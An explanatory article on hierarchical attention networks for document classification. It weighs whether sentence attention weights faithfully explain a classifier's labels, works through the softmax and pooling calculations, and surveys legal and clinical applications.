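# Sentence attention as an explanation of document classifiers

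## What does it mean to explain a classifier's decision by its sentence weights?

A document classifier assigns a label to a whole text, such as spam or not spam for an email, a topic for a question on a web forum, or a star rating for a restaurant review. Since the mid-2010s, one family of neural networks has done this using sentence attention. These networks turn each sentence into a list of numbers, give each list a weight, and choose the label from the weighted average. Software can colour the sentences by weight, and many developers show users the coloured text as the explanation of the label. Whether it does explain the label depends on what "explanation" means, and people use the word here in at least three ways.

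### From a review to a label

The standard example of such a network is the hierarchical attention network (HAN), which Yang, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (2016). They illustrate it with a short Yelp review. The customer calls the pork belly delicious, asks "scallops?", admits they don't even like scallops but says these were "a-m-a-z-i-n-g", praises the cocktails, promises to return when next in Phoenix, and ends with "Highly recommend." The network has to predict the customer's star rating from the text alone, and it correctly predicts five stars.

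A network can only do arithmetic, so the first step replaces every word with a vector, a list of numbers (200 per word in this case). At this stage "like" has the same vector in "I like scallops" as in "I don't even like scallops". The encoder, the part of the network that turns words or sentences into vectors, then adds information about context. In a HAN, the word encoder runs through the sentence once forwards and once backwards and gives each word a new vector that also reflects the words around it, a process called contextualisation.

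Next, the network has to combine the word vectors into a single vector for the sentence. A plain average would work, but it would give "and" as much weight as "delicious". Attention is a weighted average whose weights the network computes for each text, using settings learned in training. Training adjusts these settings only to make the final labels more accurate, without anyone marking which words matter.

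The HAN then repeats both steps at the sentence level. A sentence encoder mixes information between neighbouring sentences and produces a vector for each one. Sentence attention gives each vector a weight, and the weighted sum is the document vector. A last layer uses the document vector to compute a probability for each star rating. The sentence weight, which a user sees as a patch of red, is a multiplier applied near the end of this process.

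Attention is older than the HAN. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025), a survey, traces it to work by Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues on machine translation, and describes how it went from an add-on to the foundation of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the network, attention means multiplying a sentence's representation by a weight, which doesn't by itself show how much the sentence affected the label. The name probably encourages readers to think it does, because we naturally suppose that a sentence someone paid attention to affected what they concluded.

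### Why sentences make attractive explanations

A highlighted word is hard to interpret on its own, since "delicious" might come from "not delicious". The full sentence usually makes the meaning clear. Readers also have far fewer sentences than words to check. The 2013 Yelp reviews that Yang and colleagues used average about 152 words but only nine sentences. Some professions already support their conclusions with passages of text, as when a lawyer cites a passage or a clinician points to a line in the notes. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) give the example of computer-aided diagnosis, where evidence such as relevant symptoms could help a doctor judge when to trust a prediction.

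The scallops review shows two problems with using sentences to explain a decision. "I don't even like scallops" is a complaint when taken alone, and software can split the text in the wrong places. Yang and colleagues count five sentences in the review, mark six when they first print it, and show nine when they display the network's weights, because their sentence splitter broke up the scallops remark. Two of the nine are just "even." and "like.", which would explain little if highlighted.

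### Three things a highlight can mean

Suppose the screen shows a five-star prediction and, in dark red, the sentence about the amazing scallops. A user could take this to mean any of the following:

1. The network gave this sentence's vector a large weight.
2. The label depended on this sentence.
3. This sentence is good evidence for the label.

It helps to have names for these: the weight claim, the dependence claim and the evidence claim.

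The weight claim is about a number inside the network that anyone with access to the network can look up. It is true by construction, as long as the display shows the number accurately. It is also narrower than it looks, because the weight belongs to a vector into which the sentence encoder has already mixed information from other sentences. Some displays also combine weights. Yang and colleagues shade each word by its own weight multiplied by the square root of its sentence's weight. This is a sensible way to keep strong words visible in weakly weighted sentences, but it means the shade doesn't show either weight on its own.

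The dependence claim is causal. It implies that if the sentence had been missing or different, the network's output would have been at least somewhat different too. Nearly everything in the scallops review is enthusiastic, so the network might well still give it five stars if any one sentence were removed, however large that sentence's weight. The only way to find out is to observe how the network behaves.

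The claim that a sentence is evidence for a rating is a claim about restaurants. If a reviewer who doesn't like scallops calls a restaurant's scallops amazing, that is a reason to expect five stars. A person can judge this without running the network, so the judgment gives no information about what the network did.

The dependence claim can be true when the evidence claim is false, and vice versa. If a network had learned from a quirk of its training data that reviewers who mention Phoenix tend to give five stars, the label might depend on the sentence about returning to Phoenix, even though mentioning the city is poor evidence of a good meal. Conversely, the scallops sentence is excellent evidence even if deleting it doesn't change the output.

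### Faithfulness and plausibility

A rationale is the part of a text that a person or method marks as support for a label. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) uses the word for snippets of the input that can support a prediction. The sentences highlighted by a HAN are rationales in this sense, and so are the sentences a lawyer underlines by hand.

The two main standards for judging a rationale are faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to humans. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, requires a faithful rationale to be causally linked to the prediction and to contribute meaningfully to it. A highlighted sentence is therefore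 a faithful explanation if the classifier's decision does depend on that sentence.

Plausibility corresponds to the evidence claim, though a little less closely, because people sometimes find bad evidence convincing and, as Lyu and colleagues point out, different people find different evidence convincing. The practical question is how closely the highlighted sentences match what the relevant people consider good evidence.

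Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that neither faithfulness nor plausibility guarantees the other. A printout of every number inside the network would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. An explanation made up of the parts of the text that people say they would rely on would be perfectly plausible but would have nothing to do with how the network works. Implausible explanations are also ambiguous. If a highlighter picks out words like "the" and "a" in a film review, a reader can't tell from the highlights whether the network relies on those words because of some accident in its training data, or relies on "awesome" and the highlighter is wrong.

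Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate why faithfulness matters with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. An odd-looking explanation would at least put the judge on guard, but a convincing one that misrepresents the model's reasoning leads the judge to trust that reasoning more than they should.

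Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness, which matters a great deal for sentence weights. People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because if they understood the model that well they wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights don't reflect what the model relied on.

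Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strictly faithful explanations will probably never be found, and they argue for measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Such measurement is still hard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models.

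### The strong reading, then and now

The strong reading of sentence attention, which takes a large weight as proof that the classifier's decision depends on that sentence, is as old as the HAN. Yang and colleagues wrote that attention provides "insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision", although accuracy was their main aim and they called the better visualisation "a convenient side-effect". They supported the claim of insight with coloured documents in which words like "delicious" and "amazing" stand out, along with the sentences that contain them. These examples support the evidence claim, because they show that the weights fall where a person would expect.

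Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim about the scallops review. The words "I don't even like scallops" look negative in isolation, but they say that the model works out from the context that the review is positive and ignores the sentence. They may be right, but they infer a whole line of reasoning from a low weight. The splitter had already broken the remark into "I don't.", "even." and "like.", and fragments like these may instead get low weights because they contain so little.

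The strong reading is still in use ten years later. *LegalHANOpt* (Wang, 2026) trains a HAN on 3,303 Supreme Court case records to predict whether the first party wins, and presents visualisations of the attention weights as explanations of its outputs. The system ranks the most influential passages for users and highlights the top sentences and their key words. According to Wang, the attention scores show "where and how the model makes a conclusion". In Wang's example, the sentence with the highest weight says that the plaintiff presented sufficient evidence of breach of contract. Wang concludes that the prediction of a win is well motivated, because attention prioritises the facts and law that determine the verdict.

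That short argument conflates all three claims. The sentence's large weight is a fact about the network. The example gives no separate support for the further claim that the prediction depended on the sentence. It is a point of law that a breach of contract is a good reason for the plaintiff to win, and this would hold even if the network had predicted a win for an entirely different reason. The argument also involves a fourth idea, what determines the court's verdict, which may differ from what determines the network's prediction of it. Wang also defines an "interpretability score", which compares the weights with the passages that legal experts marked as significant. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this score measures plausibility.

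In *Hierarchical embedding attention for overall survival prediction in lung cancer*, Paolo, Greco and colleagues (2025) built a network that estimates a patient's risk of death from clinical reports written at an Italian hospital. For one patient, the network estimated an 86% risk of dying within 29 months. Paolo and colleagues attribute this score primarily to the patient's other illnesses, such as a previous heart attack, and to certain treatments, because the sentences mentioning them received higher attention weights (0.081 and 0.069). They infer the dependence claim from the weight claim alone.

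The same patient's height and weight also appeared in highly weighted sentences, which Paolo and colleagues found interesting. The names of scans got low weights, and they suggest this is likely because scans are routine. These readings may be correct, but people can find a similar explanation for almost any pattern of weights, so finding one is weak evidence that it is true. Paolo and colleagues also asked four domain experts whether they agreed with the highlighting, which helps assess its plausibility, and compared the weights with those of a second network trained on shuffled outcomes. The comparison can show whether the weights reflect anything learned from real outcomes, but not whether this patient's score depended on those two sentences.

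*An Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Comorbid Depression, Anxiety, and Substance Use Disorder* (Choi, Jo and Jeong, 2026) applies a HAN to 1,661 transcripts of Korean counselling sessions, with utterances in place of sentences. A shortlist is more useful here than for a restaurant review, because a session can contain hundreds of utterances. The paper uses attention to identify "pivotal utterances" and pairs it with SHAP, a separate method based on game theory that divides a prediction among the parts of the input. SHAP is at least meant to measure how the prediction depends on the input, but the outside check was again of plausibility, with three psychiatrists rating whether the top words made clinical sense.

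Choi and colleagues also describe two ways a counsellor would use the output, and each needs a different claim. Suppose the system flags a risk of substance use disorder and cites an utterance about having to stop drinking. The counsellor can take this as a cue for a deeper interview. The evidence claim is nearly enough for that use, because the remark is worth following up whatever the network did with it. Choi and colleagues also want the counsellor to be able to trace the cause of a false alarm. That requires the dependence claim, and if that claim is false, the counsellor will correct the wrong thing.

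*Explainable AI for Comprehensive Risk Assessment for Financial Reports* (2025) also uses each sentence's attention score as both its weight in the average and the basis for the sentence-level explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against trusting such weights more than an explanation that another program produces afterwards just because the weights come from inside the network and need no extra computation. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify like any other. Researchers have tested whether a classifier's decision depends on its highly weighted sentences by removing them, and often it does not.

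Some recent work is more careful. *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (2026) describes a system that looks for signs of possible HIV infection and puts attention weights on chunks of the notes rather than on sentences. Its developers use the weights to score each word's importance, but they add a test that hides items one at a time, because attention "only provides magnitude". A large weight does not show whether a passage raised or lowered the suspicion of HIV.

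## How does the network compute the weights and pool the sentences?

A HAN computes its sentence weights with a short calculation near the end of the network. Two encoders and one round of attention produce the sentence vectors used in that calculation, so the process is easiest to follow from the first word of the review.

### From words to sentence vectors

The network starts by looking up each word in a table of word vectors. Yang and colleagues made theirs with word2vec, which learns each word's vector from the words that occur near it. Only words that occurred more than five times got their own vector. All rarer words share one placeholder vector, so the network can't tell them apart.

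The word encoder is a pair of gated recurrent units (GRUs). A GRU goes through a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, which is 50 numbers long here. At each word it computes a candidate for the new summary and a gate z, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each of the 50 positions:

new summary = (1 − z) × old summary + z × candidate

If z is 0.1 at some position, the GRU keeps nine tenths of the old value there. The gate depends on the current word and the summary so far, which is how a "not" can still have an effect several words later. Joining the forward and backward GRUs' summaries at each word gives a contextualised word vector of 100 numbers.

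Word attention then weights the word vectors and adds them up, using the same formulas given below for sentences. This produces one vector per sentence, which at this point reflects only the words in that sentence.

The sentence encoder is a second pair of GRUs that runs over the sentence vectors in both directions. Its output for sentence i is h_i, again 100 numbers long. The forward half of h_i contains information from the start of the review up to sentence i, and the backward half contains information from the end back to sentence i, so in principle every h_i can carry information from every sentence. Yang and colleagues describe h_i as a summary of the neighbouring sentences that still focuses on sentence i. The formulas don't guarantee this, though it is reasonable to expect from a GRU.

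### Scores, weights and the document vector

The rest of the network fits in four lines:

- u_i = tanh(W h_i + b)
- α_i = exp(u_i · u_s) / Σ_j exp(u_j · u_s)
- v = Σ_i α_i h_i
- p = softmax(W_c v + b_c)

The first line transforms the sentence vector with a learned table of numbers W and a learned list b, and tanh squeezes each result to between −1 and 1. The network uses the resulting list, u_i, only for scoring. The dot product u_i · u_s multiplies two lists position by position and adds up the products to give the sentence's score.

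The list u_s, called the context vector, holds 100 numbers that are the same for every sentence of every review. The name is a little misleading, because u_s contains nothing about the context of any particular sentence. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them. Yang and colleagues compare the word-level version to a fixed query, "what is the informative word". The comparison is helpful, but nobody wrote the query, and the only way to find out what u_s means is to see which sentences score highly.

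The second line is the softmax. It exponentiates the scores, which makes them all positive, and divides each by the total, which makes them sum to one. Suppose a review has four sentences with scores of 1.5, 1.0, 0 and 1.0:

| Sentence | Score | exp(score) | Weight α_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 10.92 | 1.00 |

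The third sentence has a score of zero but still gets 9% of the weight, because exp(0) is 1. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, though some alternatives do.

The document vector is then 0.41 h_1 + 0.25 h_2 + 0.09 h_3 + 0.25 h_4. The weight 0.41 multiplies all 100 numbers in h_1, so it scales all of the vector's contents equally.

In the last line, W_c has one row for each label, in this case a star rating. Each row turns v into a class score, and a second softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one across the ratings. The first softmax normalizes the sentence weights in the same way, so they sum to one across the sentences.

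When explaining a label, it matters that the network fixes the sentence weights before it scores any label and uses the same weights for all of them. A large weight in a HAN is therefore not specific to one label, such as science or five stars. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a Yahoo Answers question about why zebras have stripes. The network gave large weights to the sentences with words like "zebra", "camouflage" and "predator" before it chose "Science & Mathematics" from ten topics.

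### What the weights are trained on

The network is trained using only document labels. For Yelp 2013, Yang and colleagues had 335,018 reviews, each with a star rating, and they trained on 80% of them. The loss for a review is −log of the probability the network gave the correct rating, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and 0.1 gives about 2.3. Training makes small changes to all the adjustable numbers in the network to reduce the total loss.

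The sentence weights change only as part of this process. If moving the document vector closer to h_1 would make the correct rating more probable, training adjusts W, b and u_s so that sentences like the first one score a bit higher. But training can also leave these scores alone and change the encoder, so that h_1 becomes more useful to the last layer, or so that the vector of an irrelevant sentence hardly affects the class scores whatever its weight. Yang and colleagues make a similar point when they remark that a model without attention could learn to play down words that are never important. Both solutions can lower the loss equally well, so an accurate network may have learned sensible-looking weights, but the training objective doesn't require them.

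### How the 2016 pictures were coloured

In the displays that Yang and colleagues published, red shows the sentence weight, p_s, and blue shows the adjusted word weight, √p_s · p_w.

The adjustment is there because word weights sum to one within each sentence. In a fragment such as "even.", which has two tokens (the word and the full stop), one token must get at least half the weight, however unimportant the fragment is. Multiplying the word weights by the sentence weight would correct for this, and using its square root makes the correction milder.

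In the four-sentence example, if one word from sentence 1 and one from sentence 3 each have half of the weight in their own sentence, their plain products are 0.21 and 0.05, a ratio of about 4.5. With the square root, the values are 0.32 and 0.15, so the first word looks only about twice as strong as the second. A reader who compares shades of blue across sentences will underestimate how unequal the sentence weights are.

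A HAN doesn't multiply anything by even the plain product of a word weight and a sentence weight, because the sentence encoder transforms and mixes the sentence vectors after the network applies the word weights and before it applies the sentence weights.

### What attention added to accuracy

Yang and colleagues trained three versions of their network: one averaged the vectors, one took the maximum at each position, and one used attention. The table gives the percentage of documents each version labelled correctly and the best earlier result listed in their paper for each dataset.

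| | Yelp 2013 | Yelp 2014 | Yelp 2015 | IMDB | Yahoo Answers | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier model | 65.1 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 45.3 | 71.2 | 59.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 47.8 | 75.2 | 62.9 |
| Maximum | 66.9 | 69.3 | 70.1 | 48.2 | 75.2 | 62.9 |
| Attention | 68.2 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 49.4 | 75.8 | 63.6 |

The network with attention scored highest on all six datasets, but most of the gain remained without attention. On Yelp 2013, a word-based network that ignored sentence boundaries scored 59.7. Building the document from sentences and averaging them raised the score to 67.0, and attention added another 1.2 points. The best earlier model on the Yelp and IMDB reviews was already hierarchical, so it is a closer comparison, but averaging still accounts for 1.9 of the 3.1 points gained over it on Yelp 2013.

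The comparison also doesn't isolate sentence attention. Yang and colleagues note that a HAN with all-zero context vectors simply averages, since every score is then zero and every weight is equal. They made this change for words and sentences together, so the 1.2 points are the joint contribution of both kinds of attention, and the share due to the sentence weights is unknown.

Pappas and Popescu-Belis (2017), in *Multilingual Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, found that the benefit of attention depends on the task. They classified news articles from the broadcaster Deutsche Welle and measured F1, a score out of 100 that penalises missed and wrongly added labels. Attention raised F1 from 39.3 to 43.4 on specific English topics but only from 70.0 to 71.2 on general ones, and it lowered F1 from 86.8 to 85.3 on general Ukrainian topics.

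Accuracy was only indirect evidence that the weights explain decisions. The direct evidence was only four coloured documents and some plots of the weights of the words "good" and "bad". The weight of "good" tends to be low in one-star reviews and to rise with the rating, and the weight of "bad" shows the opposite trend. This is decent evidence that a word's weight depends on its context. The plots don't cover sentences or show what happens to a document's label when the document is changed.

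### Replacing the recurrent encoders

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, soon gave better word vectors than a GRU trained from scratch. It is a Transformer, so it contextualises words by attention instead of processing them in order. But it can take in only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and many documents are much longer. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019) ran into this limit in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* with cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which averaged around 2,400 words in their training set. When they cut each case off at BERT's limit and predicted whether the court had found a violation, the F1 score was 17.0, lower than the score from tossing a coin.

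HIER-BERT, the solution from Chalkidis and colleagues, keeps the upper part of the HAN. Court documents list the facts of a case in numbered paragraphs, about 43 per case. BERT encodes each fact separately, and an attention layer weights the fact vectors and adds them up into a case vector. HIER-BERT reached an F1 of 82.0, against 80.5 for a HAN with GRUs. As they describe it, no second encoder sits between BERT and the attention layer. If so, each weight applies to a vector made from one fact alone, which makes it easier to interpret than a sentence weight in a HAN.

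Chalkidis and colleagues were more cautious about the weights than Yang and colleagues had been. In a case about police violence, their HAN gave large weights to the facts describing the beating and injuries, but also to the first fact, which seemed irrelevant. They concluded that attention scores give some indication of what affects a prediction but are "far from being justifications that legal practitioners could trust".

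Other designs apply Transformer layers across passages as well as within them. *Hierarchical Attention Transformers*, described in *An Exploration of Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Efficient Long Document Classification* (2022), have one kind of block that processes each passage separately and another that mixes information between passages. The second kind serves the same purpose as the HAN's sentence encoder but uses attention, so these networks contain many attention weights between passages. For each passage, the layer computes a row of weights over all the passages and uses it to build a new vector for that passage, not to pool the passages. Four passages give a four-by-four matrix, and the layer computes several such matrices in parallel, one for each "head".

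Networks differ in how they combine the segment vectors into one document vector. *Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification* (2022) uses two Transformer blocks across segments and then, by default, takes the maximum across segments at each vector position, which involves no weights. *Classifying Long Clinical Documents with Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) adds an empty chunk at the start of the document and uses its final vector as the document vector. The empty chunk's row of attention weights is the closest thing to a list of sentence weights, but every head in every layer has its own such row.

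A developer has to combine all these numbers into one to colour a sentence, and the choice of rule can change which sentence ranks first. Suppose one head gives sentences 1 and 2 weights of 0.60 and 0.35, and another gives them 0.05 and 0.40. Averaging the heads ranks sentence 2 first (0.375 against 0.325), but taking the larger weight for each sentence ranks sentence 1 first (0.60 against 0.40).

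*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for calculating sentence weights in models that pool tokens directly. If the document vector is a weighted sum of token vectors, the weight of a sentence is the sum of the weights of its tokens. This is exact for a plain average of tokens, where a sentence with 30 of a document's 100 tokens gets a weight of 0.30 purely because of its length. It is only approximate for attention inside a Transformer, because Gao and colleagues have to leave out several parts of the layer, including the step that adds each old vector back to the new one. They also stress that the token vectors already contain information from the rest of the document.

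### One set of weights for each label

A single set of weights is awkward when a document has several labels at once. Discharge summaries in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, have about 16 diagnosis and procedure codes each, and the sentence that supports "acidosis" is unlikely to be the one that supports "congestive heart failure". Label-wise attention deals with this by replacing u_s with a separate context vector u_ℓ for each label ℓ:

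- α_ℓi = exp(u_i · u_ℓ) / Σ_j exp(u_j · u_ℓ)
- v_ℓ = Σ_i α_ℓi h_i

Each label gets its own document vector, and a separate yes-or-no classifier decides whether the label applies. The weights for each label sum to one. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018) used this kind of attention early on to predict hospital codes, and *A Label Attention Model for ICD Coding from Clinical Text* (2020) computes its scores with a tanh step like the HAN's. Both weight words or short runs of words and have no sentence level.

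Dong, Suárez-Paniagua and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Automated Coding of Clinical Notes using Hierarchical Label-wise Attention Networks*, applied the idea to both levels of a HAN. With 50 possible codes, each sentence in their network has 50 weights and 50 sentence vectors, because the word weights depend on the code too. The ordinary HAN is the special case in which all the codes share the same weights and sentence vectors. The label-wise network takes a lot of memory, and Dong and colleagues couldn't run it on the full set of 8,921 codes. They tried both real sentences and fixed-length pieces of text as its "sentences", with a length of 25 tokens in either case, so a highlighted unit in a network like this may begin or end in the middle of a sentence.

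Liu, Perez-Concha and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Label-wise Attention Transformer Model for Explainable ICD Coding*, used much larger units than sentences. They cut each discharge summary into ten chunks of 510 tokens, encoded each chunk with a Transformer, and applied attention first to the tokens and then to the chunks. To display the weights, they multiplied each token's weight by its chunk's weight, with no square root, then summed the products for the pieces of each word and rescaled the result. The product is the multiplier of that token's vector in the document vector because this network, unlike a HAN, has no encoder between its two rounds of attention.

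Liu and colleagues also tested the upper level of attention separately, which Yang and colleagues had not done. F1 fell from 73.5 to 64.6 when they kept the token attention but replaced the chunk attention with an average, and only to 72.8 when they replaced it with a maximum. Averaging lowers F1 far more here than on restaurant reviews, probably because a code can depend on one phrase in a summary of two thousand words, while enthusiasm or disappointment tends to run through a whole review. The small loss from the maximum suggests that the network needs some way to let one chunk dominate, and that learned weights are only one such way.

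Label-wise attention doesn't always improve accuracy. When Chalkidis and colleagues predicted which articles of the human rights convention a state had violated, a label-wise network scored 57.6 and their HAN 59.9, although the label-wise network did better on rare articles. The label-wise network was also not hierarchical, so the difference in scores may not be due to label-wise attention alone.

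### Designs from 2025 and 2026

*The Application of Transformer-Based Models for Predicting Consequences of Cyber Attacks* (2025) still describes a HAN much like the one Yang and colleagues built, with pretrained word vectors and two-way GRUs at both levels. The top layer's attention is also used well outside text. *CAR-MIL* (2026) gives the same softmax and weighted sum as the standard form of attention in multiple instance learning, where a collection of items, such as the patches of a microscope slide, has a label but the individual items do not. The standard network it describes encodes each item independently, so each weight applies to a vector that holds information from only one item.

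The lung cancer network of Paolo and colleagues filters the text before it computes any weights. A separate program first finds medical entities in the reports. The network then builds each sentence vector from the tokens of those entities alone and discards any sentence that has none, so a discarded sentence has no weight rather than a low one. The entity vectors come from a Transformer, so they may still contain information from the words around them.

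A closer relative of label-wise attention appears in work on predicting which laws apply to a case. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, encode each sentence with Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT adapted to give one vector per sentence. Instead of learning a context vector from a random start, they compute one from the text of the statute:

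- q = W_q y + b_q, where y is the vector of the statute's text
- k_j = W_k x_j + b_k, where x_j is the vector of sentence j
- score of sentence j = (k_j · q) / √100

A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the network uses them to average the original vectors x_j. It ignores the order of the sentences and has no sentence encoder, so each x_j comes from a single sentence. This removes one of the main difficulties in reading a HAN's weights. But a statute can have several attention heads, and a sentence then has a separate weight in each. The network concatenates the heads' averages. Pawar and colleagues inspect the weights to find the sentences "most responsible" for a predicted statute, which is again the strong reading.

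Some recent networks use weights between sentences for other purposes. *From Global to Local* (2026) keeps its sentence vectors fixed during training, applies four attention heads within a sliding window, and uses the resulting weights to build a graph of sentences, which a second network classifies. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025* (2025), an entry in a legal prediction contest, combines ModernBERT, a newer version of BERT for longer texts, with an architecture that also represents whole spans of text.

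Other methods pool without learned weights. *Skim-Aware Contrastive Learning for Efficient Document Representation* (2025) pools its chunks by the mean or the maximum. *MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) splits documents of up to nearly a million tokens into overlapping excerpts. Its main version pools predictions instead of vectors, using the highest excerpt score for each label as the document's score for that label.

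The terms "hierarchical" and "label-wise attention" do not reliably indicate what a method weights. du Toit and Dunaiski (2025), in *Combining Language and Topic Models for Hierarchical Text Classification*, use label-wise attention over tokens, and "hierarchical" refers to a tree of labels, not to words and sentences. Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026), in *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, use what they also call label-wise attention to predict the outcomes of UK employment tribunals. They found that attention over tokens was redundant because their encoder had already contextualised the text, and that it made the network more sensitive to noise. They therefore compare a single vector for the whole case with a learned vector for each type of outcome, and normalise the scores across the outcomes. The resulting weights show how well the case matches outcomes such as "struck out"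 or "out of time", so there are no passage weights to highlight.

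## How does normalisation change what the numbers mean?

In the four-sentence example, the first sentence had a score of 1.5 and a weight of 0.41. The score comes from that sentence's vector alone. The softmax divides by a total across all four sentences, so the weight is a share that also depends on the other three scores. It can change even if the first sentence stays the same.

### What the softmax imposes

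Because the weights sum to 1, one can rise only if others fall. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) gives the rate. If the score of sentence i rises by a small amount d, its weight rises by about α_i(1 − α_i)d, and the weight of every other sentence j falls by about α_i α_j d. Raising the first sentence's score from 1.5 to 1.6 adds about 0.024 to its weight, while sentences 2 and 4 each lose 0.010 and sentence 3 loses 0.004.

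Adding the same constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged. Scores of 101.5, 101, 100 and 101 give the same weights as 1.5, 1, 0 and 1, because the factor exp(100) appears in every term and cancels. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, and the ratio of two weights is exp(s_i − s_j), where s_i and s_j are their scores. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that a sentence is irrelevant, and zero is not a neutral point.

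The weights also sum to one whether or not the document contains any evidence. In a one-sentence review, the sentence gets a weight of 1.00 even if the whole sentence is "even." Equally useless sentences get the same equal weights as equally telling ones. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, found a small example in a classifier that weights words. In the text "is this progress", all three words had negative scores, but "progress" had the highest score and so got the largest weight.

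### Longer documents, smaller weights

Now add six sentences with a score of 0 to the example. Each adds exp(0) = 1 to the total, which goes from 10.92 to 16.92, and the top weight falls from 0.41 to about 0.26. But the uniform share, which is what each sentence would get if all the weights were equal, falls faster, from 0.25 to 0.10. The first sentence goes from 1.6 times the uniform share to 2.6 times. It looks less important by one measure and more important by the other, with the same score throughout. (In a real HAN the extra sentences would also alter the scores, through the sentence encoder.)

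There is a limit on how large a weight can be in a document of L sentences. Suppose every score lies between −B and B. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(s_i) gives:

α_i = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(s_j − s_i))

No score can be more than 2B below another, so each of the L − 1 terms in the sum is at least e^(−2B). Hence:

α_max ≤ 1 / (1 + (L − 1)e^(−2B))

A HAN always meets the condition. The tanh keeps each of the 100 numbers in u_i between −1 and 1, so the score can't exceed the sum of the absolute values in the context vector u_s. That sum can serve as B and is the same for every document once training ends. If B is 1.5, the largest possible weight is 0.87 with four sentences, 0.69 with ten, and 0.12 with 151, the most sentences in any Yelp review that Yang and colleagues used.

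B could easily be larger, though. If the numbers in u_s have an average size of 0.1, B is 10 and the limit is practically 1 for any document a person would write. Because of the bound, the weights must eventually shrink as documents get longer, but this may only happen in documents much longer than a restaurant review.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that each of n softmax weights lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^(δ)/n, where δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If δ stays fixed, all the weights therefore shrink like 1/n. They also trained an attention head to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16. It focused sharply on the right item at those sizes, but its weights became more equal as the sets grew.

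In Gemma 2B, a Google language model, they measured an average δ of 5.69 across attention heads on a file of about 4,000 tokens. If δ replaces 2B in the bound above, a gap of that size limits any one token to about 7% of the weight. The same gap would allow one sentence up to 97% of the weight in a nine-sentence review and 66% in a 151-sentence review. This suggests that spreading, a serious problem for attention over thousands of tokens, is a milder one for attention over sentences.

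The gap needn't stay fixed either. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) point out that if scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, their expected range grows with the square root of log n, which works against the spreading. *SharpDraft* (2026), a paper on generating long texts faster, also separates the effect of having more tokens from the effect of a change in the gap between the top tokens and the rest, but both papers deal with tokens rather than sentences.

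### What counts as a sentence

A sentence splitter can change the shares even when the document's text stays the same. In the scallops review, the splitter that Yang and colleagues used broke one remark into four pieces, which increased the number of units from six to nine. If every unit had the same score, the remark's share would rise from one sixth (0.17) to four ninths (0.44), and every other sentence's share would fall from 0.17 to 0.11.

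With unequal scores the remark can appear to gain and lose at once. Suppose the unit containing "a-m-a-z-i-n-g" scores 1.5 before and after the split, and all other units score 0. Its weight falls from 0.47 to 0.36, because three new fragments now share the total. But the four pieces of the remark have 0.60 between them. A display that colours each fragment separately would show the remark fading, while one that adds up the pieces would show it getting stronger. (The scores are invented, and a real split would change them, since the network would encode each fragment separately.)

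A one-star review that Yang and colleagues display has ten units, two of which are only a full stop. If all ten units had equal scores, those two would get a fifth of the weight. The softmax can't give them zero weight, so the network has to learn to score them far below the other units.

### Which comparisons are legitimate

Two weights in the same document are comparable. In the example, the first sentence has 4.48 times the weight of the third, and adding the six extra sentences doesn't change this ratio. The network multiplies the first sentence's vector by a number 4.48 times as large as the one it uses for the third.

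Raw weights from different documents are not comparable, because the weights in each document sum to 1 and the average weight falls as the number of sentences rises. In the lung cancer study, Paolo and colleagues highlighted weights of 0.081 and 0.069. Both would be below the uniform share of 0.1 in a report of ten sentences, but about eight and seven times the uniform share of 0.01 in a report of a hundred.

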